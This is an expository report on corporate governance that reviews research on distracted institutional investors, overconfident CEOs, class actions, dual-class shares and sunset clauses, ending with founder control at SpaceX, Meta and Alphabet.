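The score seems to track attention. *Monitoring the Monitor* (Liu, Low and colleagues, 2020) explains that the 2017 study showed distracted institutions took part in fewer conference calls and started fewer governance proposals. According to Chicago Booth Review's *CBR Briefing #65*, managers can notice when investors are distracted, because they request fewer meetings and ask fewer critical questions on conference calls.

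Companies with distracted shareholders were more likely to announce acquisitions, particularly outside their own industry, and these deals lost shareholders money in both the short and the long run. Three years after a deal, even buyers with attentive shareholders had returned about 4% less than researchers expected, but buyers with highly distracted shareholders had fallen nearly 10% short, Chicago Booth Review reports. That is a gap of about 6 percentage points, though returns over three years are noisy.

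### Directors slacken too

Distracted investors also seem to weaken boards. Liu and colleagues used the same kind of score to study how mutual funds vote on independent directors. Directors counted as problematic if they had social ties to the CEO or sat on too many boards. When a fund's distraction rose by one standard deviation, the fund became 7.5% less likely to vote against a problematic director. Distracted funds also relied more on the recommendations of proxy advisers, the firms that advise investors how to vote.

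Shareholders rarely vote a director off a board, so these votes influence directors mainly by embarrassing them and hurting their prospects. Directors still appeared to respond to how closely investors were watching. When investors' distraction rose by one standard deviation, poor attendance became almost 17% more likely and boards held 2.6% fewer meetings. The drop in meetings is small, about one every five years for a board that meets eight times a year. But companies also appointed and reappointed more problematic directors while investors were distracted, and those appointments can outlast the distraction.

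Companies with distracted investors made more diversifying mergers, overpaid their CEOs more and had lower market values, but only if problematic directors sat on the board or its main committees. This suggests that companies need investors to monitor them mainly when the board is compromised. It may also help explain why Kolasinski and Li found no measurable benefit from having a large institutional shareholder, since a fund with 5% of the shares does little for the company if the fund is distracted or the board is already doing its job.

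A fund also watches a company more closely when the company makes up more of its portfolio. Ward, Yin and Zeng, in *Motivated Monitoring by Institutional Investors and Firm Investment Efficiency*, estimated how much each US company should have invested between 1995 and 2015 and counted anything above that as overinvestment. They measured how much of each company belonged to institutions that had it among their largest holdings. A one-standard-deviation increase in this ownership reduced overinvestment by $60.1 million a year at an average company with $2.6 billion in assets.

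The $60.1 million is about 2.3% of assets, which is large compared with the effect of SOX, after which the extra investment associated with a markedly more confident CEO fell by about 0.4% of assets. Ward and colleagues relied on the yearly reshuffling of the Russell stock indexes, which changes who owns a company's shares for reasons unrelated to its management. Liu and colleagues warn that studies using these reshuffles have run into problems and reached inconclusive results, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its estimated size.

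### Harm to people who own no shares

Nearly all the findings so far concern losses to shareholders. In *Institutional Investor Distraction and Unethical Business Practices*, Neukirchen, Köchling and Posch asked whether distraction also leads companies to harm others. They matched distraction scores with a database of penalties above $5,000 for offences that included pollution, unsafe workplaces and mistreatment of consumers. Their data covered 9,887 company-years in the United States from 2000 to 2017.

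A one-standard-deviation rise in investor distraction was associated with 5.1% more violations and 30.7% higher penalties. The much larger increase in penalties suggests that some of the additional offences were serious. The effect was mostly stronger at companies with larger boards, fewer independent directors and less coverage by financial analysts, so other monitors can partly make up for distracted investors. The published version, *Institutional distraction and illegal business practices* (Neukirchen, Köchling and Posch, 2025), adds that the effect was stronger when the distracted investors were those with the most reason to monitor.

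This is some of the best evidence that attentive investors protect outsiders as well as themselves. They probably do so because a penalty or a scandal lowers the value of their shares. The protection therefore covers harm that the law punishes and that somebody is likely to discover, but it may not cover harm that no law yet addresses, or harm to the public that doesn't affect the company's finances.

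These distraction studies all cover CEOs in general, not just overconfident ones, and the researchers mostly interpret the results as an agency problem. Neukirchen and colleagues think managers weigh what they could gain against the risk to their careers. The 2014 paper by Kempf and colleagues found that CEOs with distracted shareholders were also more likely to receive share grants with suspiciously good timing, which is hard to explain as honest optimism.

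An overconfident CEO has nothing to hide and so would not wait for investors to look away before making a deal. Investor distraction should still matter if it means that nobody objects. Its effect could be smaller than for a CEO who deliberately times bad decisions for when investors are distracted, or larger, because an overconfident CEO has more bad ideas for investors to object to. Kwon and colleagues' results favour a larger effect, but their study measured the threat of intervention, not investor attention.

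### Suing over an optimistic forecast

Shareholders who lose money because they believed a company's false statements can sue together in a securities class action. Banerjee, Humphery-Jenner and colleagues (2018), in *Executive overconfidence and securities class actions*, examined which US companies faced such suits between 1996 and 2012, mainly using an option-based measure of overconfidence. In an average year, shareholders sued about 4.5% of companies whose CEOs were not classed as overconfident. Having an overconfident CEO added 1.54 percentage points to that risk, an increase of about a third. If the risk stayed the same every year, an overconfident CEO who served for ten years would have a 46% chance of facing at least one suit, compared with 37% for other CEOs.

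The result also held when the researchers identified overconfident CEOs by their money-losing share purchases or by press coverage, and when they excluded dismissed suits. Overconfidence among the other senior executives raised the risk further. Before SOX, the CEO's overconfidence affected the risk only at companies that did not yet meet the new governance standards.

Shareholders can win such a case under US law even if the CEO was sincere. They have to show that the CEO misled the market intentionally or recklessly, not just carelessly. A CEO who promises that a delayed factory will open by spring, without asking the engineers, may believe the promise and still be reckless. Banerjee and colleagues also argue that overconfident CEOs are slower to disclose bad news because they expect to fix the problem before anyone loses money.

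CEOs showed fewer signs of overconfidence after a suit, and their overconfidence had less influence on the risk of further suits. Companies that shareholders had sued under one CEO were also less likely to choose an overconfident successor. This resembles what Kolasinski and Li found after CEOs lost money on their own shares. A fall in the share price could again be the real cause, since it often comes before a lawsuit and lowers option-based overconfidence scores. Banerjee and colleagues report that their results hold after adjusting for share performance, which answers part of this objection.

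However, securities class actions punish false statements, so they don't penalize a CEO for a terrible acquisition that was described accurately. They also compensate people who bought the company's shares but not people injured by its products.

### When investors are optimistic too

Investors may share the CEO's optimism, or want the company to grow faster than it safely can. But the argument so far relies on the assumption that they see the company's prospects more clearly than the CEO does.

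The class actions provide some evidence for this. Shareholders can claim a loss only if they bought at a price that was too high, so every well-founded suit involves investors who believed the optimistic story. They may have believed it only because executives gave them false information, but that would still be a problem, since investors, like directors, get much of their information from the company. Jia's *Governing Shareholder Intervention* analyses how managers use disclosures to influence whether shareholders intervene. It also notes that many investors care mostly about short-term results and can push a company in the wrong direction.

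Investors sometimes push for growth. In Ward and colleagues' study, the same attentive owners who reduced overinvestment also reduced underinvestment, by $22.8 million a year at the average company. Ward and colleagues also mention two working papers with opposite results. In one, index funds led companies to invest less and make fewer diversifying acquisitions. In the other, institutional investors led smaller companies to invest more. Pressure to invest more is good for shareholders if the company was investing too little, but it does not restrain an overconfident CEO.

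The group of shareholders who vote also changes. *The Voting Premium* (2026) presents a model in which shareholders differ in their attitudes to management, time horizons and appetite for risk, and the mix of shareholders depends on how they expect votes to go. Similarly, at a company with a charismatic CEO, sceptics could sell to enthusiasts until, after a few years, the CEO answers mainly to people who bought the shares because they liked the plan.

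For ordinary acquisitions, though, investors don't seem to share the enthusiasm. They reacted negatively to overconfident CEOs' bids in Malmendier and Tate's data, and Baker found that activists generally push for less investment. The objection is more convincing during a boom. In the acquisition waves that Xu studied, investors reacted better to overconfident CEOs' deals than to those of other CEOs, and early timing explained little of the difference. The announcement returns can't show whether the deals were better or investors shared the CEOs' excitement. If investors did share it, their pressure is weakest when overconfident CEOs are spending the most.

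### Which pressures need votes

Activist campaigns depend most heavily on votes. A fund with 3% of the shares matters to a CEO because the holders of the other 97% might side with it. Many institutions that could do so don't vote. In *Optional Shareholder Voting*, Iliev and Lowry (2026) studied institutional managers for whom voting is optional, such as hedge funds and private wealth managers, and found that only 44% vote on executive pay. Those that do vote have a lot of influence, because the shares they vote are worth twice as much as those voted by mutual funds.

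| Pressure | What gives it force | If a founder holds most of the votes |
|---|---|---|
| Activist campaign | Other shareholders may elect the activist's directors | The founder can defeat it alone |
| Votes against a director | Embarrassment and possible loss of the seat | Only the embarrassment remains |
| Private talks and hard questions | Good arguments, and the votes behind them | Only the arguments remain |
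| Class action | A court can award damages | Still available, unless the company restricts suits, as SpaceX does |
| Higher borrowing costs | Lenders can refuse or charge more | Still available |

Private talks are the hardest of these to classify. In a survey that Liu and colleagues cite, 45% of institutional investors said they had met with boards without management present. Investors don't need a vote to hold such a meeting, but directors may listen less closely to an investor who has no say in whether they keep their seats. The ordinary attention in the distraction studies is hard to classify for the same reason. Some of its effect must come from investors' questions alone and some from what investors could do if they disliked the answers, but the studies don't separate the two.

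Lenders can put pressure on a CEO without votes, by charging the company more to borrow. *Institutional Investor Attention, Agency Conflicts, and the Cost of Debt* (2022) reports that companies pay more to borrow when their shareholders are distracted, and that the increase is larger when the CEO is powerful. The increase comes mainly from institutions that own both the company's shares and its debt, which can see directly that shareholders have stopped watching. As in Malmendier and Tate's model, though, higher borrowing costs restrain an overconfident CEO only if the company needs outside money.

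## Companies with dual-class shares: decisions and dismissals where votes are concentrated

A founder with most of the votes can outvote any activist investor and replace any director who objects. Companies with dual-class shares therefore show what happens to decisions and dismissals when other investors lose much of their leverage. Adams and Ferreira (2026), in *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms*, estimate that about 35% of the US companies that listed in 2025 had dual-class shares, up from about 10% in 2000. Founder-led technology companies account for much of the recent growth.

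In 2008 Adams and Ferreira concluded that research had not established whether separating votes from economic ownership costs ordinary shareholders money. They have now reviewed the later work and still find the evidence inconclusive.

### Worse deals where the wedge is wider

Masulis, Wang and Xie (2009), in *Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies*, looked for harm in particular decisions. They studied 503 US dual-class companies from 1995 to 2003, where executives and directors together held an average of 67% of the votes and 39% of the economic value. They mostly used the ratio of these insiders' share of the votes to their share of the value, which averaged about 2.2, and got similar results with the difference between the two shares (the wedge). The founder in the earlier example, with 71% of the votes and 20% of the value, has a ratio of 3.6.

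The table shows how four outcomes changed when the ratio rose by one standard deviation, with other company characteristics held constant.

| Outcome | Data | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Five-day announcement return on an acquisition | 410 acquisitions | 1.04 percentage points lower |
| Value to shareholders of an extra dollar of company cash | 2,440 company-years | 8 cents lower |
| Value to shareholders of an extra dollar of capital spending | 1,164 company-years | 27 cents lower |
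| CEO's yearly pay | 791 company-years | $1.05 million higher |

Among the acquirers, one standard deviation is roughly the difference between the average company and the founder's company in the example. If the company is worth $1 billion, a return one percentage point lower costs its shareholders about $10 million per deal. The pay difference is also large relative to the $3.5 million that the average CEO in the data earned. The result for cash is the weakest of the four and is not significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.067).

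In this sample, the acquirer's ordinary shareholders gained 1.4% on average over the five days. A wider wedge often went with a smaller gain rather than a loss, but a one-standard-deviation increase in the wedge also raised the chance of a negative return by about 6 percentage points.

Companies whose insiders had a wide wedge were also less likely to withdraw from acquisitions that investors disliked. For the quarter of deals that investors received worst, Masulis and colleagues estimated that the acquirer had a 9.3% chance of withdrawing where the wedge was narrowest and a 0.6% chance where it was widest. These estimates are rough because acquirers withdrew only 24 of the 434 deals in this test, but the difference is in the direction one would expect if investors' disapproval matters less to insiders they can't remove.

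### Self-interest or an honest mistake

Masulis and colleagues interpret all four results as evidence of an agency problem. Insiders share the cost of a wasteful acquisition in proportion to their stake, so those who own 20% of a company bear only a fifth of the loss, but they keep all the prestige and pay that come with running a larger company.

Overconfidence could produce part of the same pattern. A founder with secure votes can go ahead with a deal that he or she sincerely believes in, even if the directors and the market disapprove. That would explain the poor acquisitions and capital spending, and the reluctance to withdraw. Investors would also value cash less if such a founder was likely to spend it badly.

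Higher pay is harder to explain by overconfidence. Masulis and colleagues considered whether incompetent managers might explain their results, but saw no compelling reason for such managers to earn more. Much the same is true of overconfident managers, although a CEO who overrates his or her own work may sincerely feel underpaid.

The size of the founder's economic stake helps distinguish overconfidence from self-interest. A founder who expects a deal to make money has no reason to hold back because of a large stake. If honest overconfidence were the whole problem, a smaller stake should make little difference once insiders had a secure majority of the votes. Yet at companies where insiders held at least half the votes, acquisition returns fell by 1.0 percentage point for each one-point increase in the ratio of insiders' votes to their economic stake, compared with 0.7 in the full sample.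 Much of the variation in the ratio at these companies comes from the insiders' stake, so this result favours self-interest. It isn't decisive, because insiders who have sold most of their shares may run older or larger companies that differ in other ways.

The price of votes is weak evidence in the other direction. If control brings private benefits, shares with extra votes should cost more at companies where those benefits are large. Masulis and colleagues found a higher premium for votes where the CEO's pay was unusually high, but no significant link between the premium and poor acquisitions. The lack of a link is what one would expect if the acquisitions were mistakes that benefited nobody. But the acquisition test had only 58 observations and could easily have missed a real link.

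No study appears to have identified overconfident CEOs from their options or share purchases and then compared those at dual-class companies with those at companies where each share has one vote. The closest is Kolasinski and Li's test of whether overconfidence was more strongly linked to acquisitions when the CEO held more votes, but the average CEO in their data held only about 4% of the votes. The idea that concentrated votes make overconfidence more damaging is therefore an inference from separate findings about each.

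Such a test could also distinguish honest mistakes from selfish ones. A founder who buys more of the company's shares before a bad acquisition probably believed in it, while one who sells probably didn't. Overconfident founders would generally be slow to sell shares they consider undervalued, which would tend to keep their wedge narrow. If so, the companies with the widest wedges may not have the most overconfident founders.

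### How often founders lose the job

Aran, Broughman and Pollman (2025), in *CEO Turnover at Dual-Class Firms*, checked whether nobody can dismiss the founder of a dual-class company, as critics of these shares often assume. They studied US companies that had venture capital backing and listed between 2002 and 2020. They matched each of the 79 that gave insiders extra votes with two companies of similar size, age and industry that did not. Founders ran 89% of the dual-class companies when they listed, compared with 42% of the others. The study followed each CEO until July 2025.

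| | Dual-class companies | Matched companies |
|---|---|---|
| CEO still in place in July 2025 | 43% | 26% |
| CEO left when another company bought theirs | 15% | 31% |
| CEO resigned or the board replaced them | 38% | 39% |
| Median time from listing to departure | 5.6 years | 4.4 years |

CEOs of dual-class companies stayed in office about a year longer than other CEOs, mainly because their companies were acquired less often. They resigned or lost their jobs for other reasons about as often as other CEOs. Adams and Ferreira, who studied a broader set of listings, found no evidence that CEOs of dual-class companies stay in office longer.

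Poor performance led to departures at both kinds of company. A CEO whose company's shares had been in the best-performing fifth, relative to their industry, had a 4% to 5% chance of leaving in the following year. For the worst-performing fifth, the chance was 18% to 19%.

To estimate how many departures poor performance caused, Aran and colleagues used the departure rate among the best performers as the background rate, since those CEOs presumably left for other reasons. In any other group, the total departure rate is P = a + q − aq, where a is the background rate and q is the chance that poor performance alone would end a CEO's tenure that year. Subtracting aq avoids double-counting CEOs who would have left for both reasons. With a background rate of 4% and a total rate of 18%, q is about 15%. Poor performance accounted for 66% of all departures at dual-class companies and 59% at the others.

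These percentages are weak evidence that extra votes don't protect a failing CEO, because the margin of error on the 7-point difference runs from 46 points in one direction to 56 in the other. The study shows that some dual-class CEOs do leave after bad results, but their votes could still give them substantial protection.

A more serious limitation is that few CEOs in the sample controlled their companies, so the findings may not apply to founders who do. The average dual-class CEO held 26% of the votes, and only 11 of the 79 held more than half. Venture capital investors often had extra votes too, and together they held an average of 37% of the total. CEOs left more often where these investors had more votes. Even with 20 votes per share, the two founders of the ride-hailing company Lyft together held only about 48% of all votes. One of them, Logan Green, stepped down as CEO four years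 after the company listed.

The other limitation is that a CEO who leaves the job may keep control. Of 31 CEOs of dual-class companies who left for reasons other than a sale or death, 21 kept some role at the company, and 16 of those became chair of the board. On average, the 31 still held 36% of the votes, and four later returned as CEO. A successor who wants to cancel the founder's favourite project may have to persuade the founder first.

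Aran and colleagues suggest that founders whose wealth is tied up in the company have good reason to step aside when it does badly, because the shares might recover without them. This argument is weaker for an overconfident founder, who is likely to think that leaving would make things worse. They also suggest that outsiders gain influence when a struggling company needs money. In Malmendier and Tate's model, too, having to raise money restrains an overconfident CEO. A founder with a majority of the votes and plenty of company cash escapes both pressures.

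### Would a founder with fewer shares sell more easily?

The lower rate of takeovers in this study conflicts with a theory that Adams and Ferreira discuss. In a model that Ferreira published with Ornelas and Turner in 2015, dual-class shares can make it easier for a better manager to take over. The current controller knows more about the company than the bidder and uses that knowledge to hold out for a high price. If a small block of shares carries control, the bidder has to buy fewer shares, so the two sides have less to disagree about.

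The model concerns private information, but similar reasoning might apply to overconfidence. Suppose a founder thinks a company is worth $1,200 million, while a bidder could make it worth $1,100 million. If control requires 51% of the shares, the founder wants $612 million for a block worth $561 million to the bidder. If control requires only 10%, the founder wants $120 million for a block worth $110 million. A bidder willing to pay an extra $20 million for control could meet the founder's price for the 10% block but not for the 51% block.

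Adams and Ferreira cite a study in which a change of control became more likely after insiders reduced their economic stake while keeping their votes. But founders may refuse any price they are likely to be offered, especially if they expect to achieve great things with the company. The takeover rate among Aran and colleagues' companies suggests that this refusal matters more in practice than a reduced stake, although companies that don't want a buyer may be more likely to choose dual-class shares.

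### Half a century of companies that changed their shares

*The Dynamic Trade-Off of Dual-Class Shares* (Kim, Levit and Michaely, 2019, revised August 2026) provides the most detailed evidence in favour of dual-class shares. Kim, Levit and Michaely assembled data on 1,151 US dual-class companies between 1971 and 2022. They first argue that shareholders might want a founder to be protected from dismissal, because building a company takes years of work that has little value anywhere else. If shareholders can dismiss the founder once the work is done, the founder has less reason to do it.

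In their model, secure founders work harder but also take more for themselves as they become entrenched. After t years, a founder diverts a fraction b = φ(1 − e^(−τt)) of the company's cash flow, where φ is the largest fraction the founder will ever take and τ is the speed of entrenchment. As an invented example, suppose the secure founder's extra effort raises cash flow by 25%, φ is 30% and τ is 0.1.

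| Years | Fraction the founder diverts | Shareholders' cash flow, if a one-vote company's is 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 121 |
| 5 | 12% | 110 |
| 10 | 19% | 101 |
| 20 | 26% | 93 |

Shareholders do better at first and worse later. Share prices reflect what investors expect in the later years, so the price advantage would disappear before the cash flow advantage.

To test the model, Kim and colleagues compared 186 companies that introduced dual-class shares after listing with similar companies that kept one vote per share. In the year of the change, Tobin's q, which is a company's market value divided by the accounting value of its assets, rose by 0.21 relative to the comparison group. For a company with $1 billion in assets, that equals $210 million in market value. The gain lasted about five years and had essentially vanished by the tenth. Companies that abolished their extra votes showed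 roughly the reverse, with a fall in value that later faded.

Investors' first reactions also depended on how long a company had been listed. When companies listed for 12 years or less announced dual-class shares, their share prices rose by an average of 2.9% over seven days. For companies listed longer, the reaction was 3.5 percentage points lower, or slightly negative.

The effect on innovation lasted longer than the effect on value. Companies that introduced dual-class shares later produced more patents that other inventors cited, and companies that abolished them produced fewer. The case against overconfident founders has to account for the possibility that some projects outsiders would have stopped were good.

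Older dual-class companies had more trouble cutting back. Among companies with weak sales growth, their investment responded less to market value than that of other companies of the same age. Younger companies showed no such difference. Kim and colleagues attribute this to entrenched founders protecting what they have built. The pattern also fits an overconfident founder, who treats a low share price as the market's mistake and keeps investing. Such a founder might take nothing from shareholders but still follow a plan that no longer suits the company.

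### Acquisitions by Swiss companies

Other evidence in favour of dual-class shares comes from Switzerland, where they were once common. Nearly half of listed Swiss companies had them in the early 1990s, compared with about 6% in the United States. *The Value of Dual-Class Shares in Switzerland* (von der Crone and Plaksen, 2010) studied 145 companies between 1992 and 2008 and found that dual-class companies' acquisitions were no worse than those of other companies, and were better from 2000 to 2008.

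They link the improvement partly to stricter accounting. Until the mid-1990s, Swiss companies could hide reserves of cash and use them to disguise losses, and they didn't have to combine their subsidiaries' accounts with their own. New rules ended both practices for listed companies. If this explanation is right, better information can protect shareholders even where founders or families keep most of the votes. But other things also changed in those years, including which companies still had dual-class shares.

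The Swiss and American acquisition studies conflict less directly than they seem to. von der Crone and Plaksen compared companies with and without dual-class shares, while Masulis and colleagues mainly compared dual-class companies with wide and narrow wedges. Dual-class shares could do little harm on average but still do harm where a founder holds most of the votes but only a small stake. However, Masulis and colleagues also compared their dual-class companies with similar companies that had one vote per share, and found lower acquisition returns at the dual-class ones.

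### Which founders get the extra votes

A founder with an exciting company can demand extra votes that investors would refuse other founders. Because founders don't receive these votes at random, dual-class shares can look better or worse than they are.

Suppose 100 companies have excellent prospects and would each be worth $150 million with one vote per share, while 100 ordinary companies would each be worth $100 million. Dual-class shares reduce the value of any company by 10%. Investors accept them from 60 of the excellent companies but only 20 of the ordinary ones. The average dual-class company is then worth about $124 million and the average one-vote company about $117 million. Dual-class shares would therefore appear to add about $7 million in value, even though they reduce the value of each excellent company that uses them by $15 million and each ordinary one by $10 million.

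The bias can run the other way when the companies with extra votes are mostly old family businesses in slow industries. In the Swiss data, dual-class companies were worth much less than others in a simple comparison. Von der Crone and Plaksen then modelled which companies choose dual-class shares and adjusted for it, and the estimated effect became strongly positive. Because the adjustment reversed the result, the new estimate depends heavily on whether their model of that choice is right. When Masulis and colleagues made a similar adjustment to the American data, their findings hardly changed.

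*How Do Family Ownership, Control and Management Affect Firm Value?*, a study of the 500 largest US companies from 1994 to 2000, found that family ownership added value when the founder was CEO, or was chair with a hired CEO, but that dual share classes reduced this benefit. On this evidence, a comparison that doesn't separate the founder's role from concentrated voting power might attribute the founder's contribution to the voting structure.

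Kim and colleagues handle the problem of selection best, because they follow the same companies before and after a switch to dual-class shares. Before switching, these companies had followed the same trend as the others, so their later rise in value wasn't just the continuation of an earlier trend. The study also compared companies on exchanges that allowed the switch in the early 1980s with similar companies on the New York exchange, which did not. The gain was similar in size, though this test included only 22 switches. But shareholders generally have to approve a switch, and they are more likely to do so for a founder they already trust, so the results may not apply to a founder who insists on extra votes before the company goes public.

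Selection may also make overconfidence more common among dual-class founders. A founder who is sure that investors will wrongly doubt the plan has a strong reason to demand protection from them, and investors may grant it mainly to people with spectacular records, some of whom succeeded by taking risks that would usually fail. Dual-class companies might then make more overconfident decisions because of who runs them, even if the extra votes changed nobody's behaviour. Taking those votes away would still let someone else stop the decisions. Adams and Ferreira acknowledge that protecting founders with good judgement also protects mistaken ones.

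### What a time limit would do

Sunset clauses are meant to keep the early benefits of dual-class shares and avoid the later drawbacks. These charter terms convert extra-vote shares into ordinary ones after a set time or event, which would cut the founder's share of the votes in the earlier example from 71% to 20%. Time limits are typically seven or ten years. Institutional Shareholder Services, which advises investors how to vote, opposes dual-class shares unless they have a time limit of seven years or less.

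The case for a time limit rests on evidence that the drawbacks of dual-class shares grow as a company ages. An earlier version of the half-century study, by Kim and Michaely alone, found that young dual-class companies were worth more than comparable companies but lost this advantage over time. As Aran and colleagues summarise it, the older companies fell behind in profit margins, innovation and labour productivity. The 2026 version still finds that the advantage in value fades, but now finds a lasting increase in patents among companies that adopt dual-class shares.

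Kim and colleagues now argue that time limits have a drawback that their supporters overlook: a founder who knows that control will end has less reason to put years of work into the company. They report that abolishing extra votes had no discernible effect on value at companies with sunset clauses, while value initially fell at companies without them. They infer that the clauses had already weakened the founders' incentives, so there was less to lose. A simpler explanation is that investors knew about the clause in advance, so the share price may have reflected the change long before it happened.

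A time limit would probably affect an overconfident founder less, because such a founder expects the company to be thriving by the deadline and shareholders to want him or her to stay. The limit would then do little to reduce the founder's effort or to make the founder more careful.

A time limit on the founder's extra votes restores shareholders' power to overrule or replace the founder after seven or ten years. Until then, the founder keeps those votes, and the limit does not correct the founder's judgement. It could even encourage a founder who fears losing control to make the biggest acquisition before the deadline.

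There is little evidence yet on whether shareholders use the power they gain when a dual-class structure expires. Of the 79 dual-class companies that Aran and colleagues followed, 37 had time limits on the structure, averaging 9.6 years. Only seven reached the deadline with their original CEO still in place, and two of those CEOs left afterwards. Median CEO tenure was 4.3 years at companies with a time limit and 6.6 years at those without one, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.19). At 21 of the 37 companies, the CEO left at least two and a half years before the deadline, so the approaching loss of votes probably didn't cause the departure.

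A time limit on dual-class shares would matter most for the few founders who hold an outright majority and whose companies do well enough for them to stay. Clauses triggered by an event are less likely to affect these founders. Aran and colleagues cite an earlier draft by Kim and colleagues, who found that clauses tied to the founder's shareholding or to a transfer of shares rarely end a dual-class structure.

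If a product does irreversible damage to people outside the company in year three, shareholders who regain voting power in year seven are too late to prevent it, and their main interest is the value of their shares.

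## Founder control at SpaceX, Meta and Alphabet: which checks are missing

Few of the chief executives in the dual-class studies held a majority of the votes, so average results for those companies are a poor guide to founders who do. Three large AI developers have such founders. Elon Musk controls SpaceX, which bought his AI company xAI in February 2026 and listed its shares in June. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together control Alphabet, Google's parent company, but Sundar Pichai runs it.

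| | SpaceX | Meta | Alphabet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' share of the votes | 82.3% | Over 61% | 52.7% |
| Founders' economic stake | 46% to 48% | 14% | Under 11% of the voting stock |
| Dismissing the CEO | Only with Musk's consent | The board can, but Zuckerberg can replace the board | The board can, unless the founders object |
| Board approval | Independent majority not required | Independent majority, which Zuckerberg elects | Outside chair, on a board the founders elect |
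| Shareholder vote | Musk decides | Zuckerberg decides | The founders decide if they agree |
| Lawsuit | No class actions, and other suits restricted | Available | Available |
| Hostile takeover | Needs Musk | Needs Zuckerberg | Needs at least one founder |
| Sale of shares | Available | Available | Available |

Published figures for Musk's voting share vary. Tully (2026), in *‘It’s crazy’: SpaceX could set records as the least shareholder-friendly public company*, gave 79% in May. The prospectus in SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on June 3, put it at 82.4% after the listing, or 82.3% if the banks running the sale fully exercised their option to buy extra shares. They did, according to SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering* (2026). The share counts in the prospectus imply that Musk owns about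 46% of the company, excluding his unexercised options. Barchart's *Elon Musk Owns Nearly Half of SpaceX* puts his stake at 48.4%.

The gap between Zuckerberg's share of the votes and his share of the equity is about 47 percentage points, compared with 34 to 36 for Musk. This makes Meta look worse if the concern is self-interest, but the size of the gap matters less for an honest misjudgement than whether anyone can refuse the chief executive.

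### Who could dismiss the chief executive

SpaceX has Class A shares with one vote each and Class B shares with ten. Only Class B holders can remove Musk as chief executive, as chair or from the board, and he owns about 92% of that class. Wang and Binnie reported for Reuters in April 2026 that boards typically keep the formal authority to remove a CEO, even when founders have extra votes. Harvard law professor Lucian Bebchuk told them that SpaceX's provision "is not common".

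Meta's executives serve at the board's discretion, according to the *Definitive Proxy Statement* (2026) it sent shareholders before their annual meeting. This is the usual arrangement, and it means the directors could dismiss Zuckerberg, but he could then use his votes to replace them and return. The threat of dismissal still gives Meta's directors a little power that SpaceX's directors lack, because carrying it out would force a public fight that Zuckerberg might prefer to avoid.

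Musk could also sell most of his stake without losing this protection. Class B shares generally become Class A shares when their owner sells them, and people other than Musk hold about 477 million Class B shares. He would keep a majority of the class with slightly more than that, or less than 4% of all SpaceX shares. He could still choose most of the board, because Class B holders elect 51% of the directors, rounded up, or five on a board of nine. The Council of Institutional Investors (2026), which represents pension funds and other large investors, objected that this right lasts as long as a single Class B share exists. A sunset clause would have ended it after seven or ten years.

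Alphabet's chief executive is easier to remove. Pichai answers to a board chaired by John Hennessy, and Alphabet (2026) listed Page, Brin and Pichai among its ten nominees for director. If the founders lost faith in Pichai, they could elect directors who would dismiss him. Few hired CEOs face owners with that much power and knowledge of the business. *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, a shareholder proposal in the PRI investor network's database, objects that the founders keep this control although they no longer run the company. But separating control from management makes it easier to restrain an overconfident CEO.

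Page and Brin's control over Pichai works as a check only if they see a project more clearly than he does. If they are keener on it than he is, their voting power puts pressure on him to pursue it, and a cautious CEO might go along to keep the job. Nobody can remove Page and Brin as controlling shareholders. Neither has a majority of the votes alone, though, so other shareholders could decide a vote on which the two disagreed.

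### Boards that the founder elects

SpaceX is a controlled company, so it does not need a majority of independent directors. It plans to use some of the exemptions this status allows and does not expect every member of its pay and nominations committee to be independent. Some of its directors and key employees also work for Musk's other companies or sit on their boards. Musk is chief executive, chief technical officer and chair.

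Musk controlled both companies when SpaceX bought xAI, which had bought his social network X in March 2025. The deal needed review by independent directors, because a director who depends on Musk for a board seat is badly placed to question whether it was good for SpaceX's other owners.

How the purchase turns out won't show whether Musk was overconfident, because luck also affects whether a gamble succeeds. Calling him overconfident would require knowing what he expected in February and what evidence he had against it. People who bought shares in June could read in the prospectus that the AI business had made large operating losses since it began, that commercial demand for the most advanced models remained largely unproven and that the spending would take years to pay off. SpaceX (2026) reported in August that the AI business had lost $1.3 billion in the second quarter on revenue of $2.6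 billion, a smaller loss than before. In the same quarter, $15.8 billion of the company's $18.4 billion in capital spending went on computing for AI.

Meta's board looks much stronger on paper. Eleven of its twelve nominees in 2026 counted as independent, as did every member of the committee on pay and nominations. But the committee's chair, Peggy Alford, was chief financial officer of Zuckerberg's philanthropic organisation from 2017 to 2019. Three other directors, Patrick Collison, Andrew Houston and Tony Xu, run companies they co-founded. They may understand the temptations of the job better than most directors, or sympathise with a founder who doesn't want oversight.

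### Votes that cannot change the result

At Meta's annual meeting in May 2026, a proposal to give every share one vote received 26.5% support. *Meta AGM Results*, a newsletter's tally, estimates that support was 85.2% excluding Zuckerberg's shares, assuming he voted them all as the board recommended. Supporters of an earlier version put backing among outside shareholders at a similar 84% in 2024, according to PRI.

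The same recalculation shows how little outside shareholders can do about a director. John Elkann, who had attended at least 70% of his meetings but less than the usual 75%, kept his seat with 82.7% of all votes, though he won only 44.6% without Zuckerberg's. One vote per share would not have changed this result by itself, because Elkann would still have won about 55% with Zuckerberg's stake counted.

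Alphabet's shareholders rejected all ten outside proposals at their June 2026 meeting, but the founders' votes had settled the results in advance. SpaceX's shareholders will struggle even to get a proposal onto the ballot. To propose anything other than a director nominee, a shareholder or group must hold 3% of the voting shares, worth about $53 billion at the listing price, for six months. They must also ask holders of at least 67% of the votes for support. Since all shareholders other than Musk together hold less than 18%, they would have to ask Musk.

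### Suing SpaceX

SpaceX has gone further than most founder-controlled companies by restricting shareholder lawsuits, a check that doesn't depend on votes. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *SpaceX becomes the first major IPO issuer to implement the SEC's new* (2026), shareholders must take most disputes to the Texas Business Court and give up the right to a jury. If another court makes a final ruling refusing to transfer a case there, the dispute goes to private arbitration. If the courts won't enforce arbitration either, it goes to a federal court in Houston. Under the June prospectus, arbitration is a fallback, though Tully described it as compulsory for all shareholder claims.

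Shareholders can't bring a class action, whichever forum hears the case. Suppose a false statement about current sales costs a million shareholders $300 each. A joint claim for $300 million would easily pay for lawyers, but no shareholder would spend $50,000 to recover $300 alone. SpaceX acknowledged in the prospectus that a small claim could cost more to bring than the shareholder might recover.

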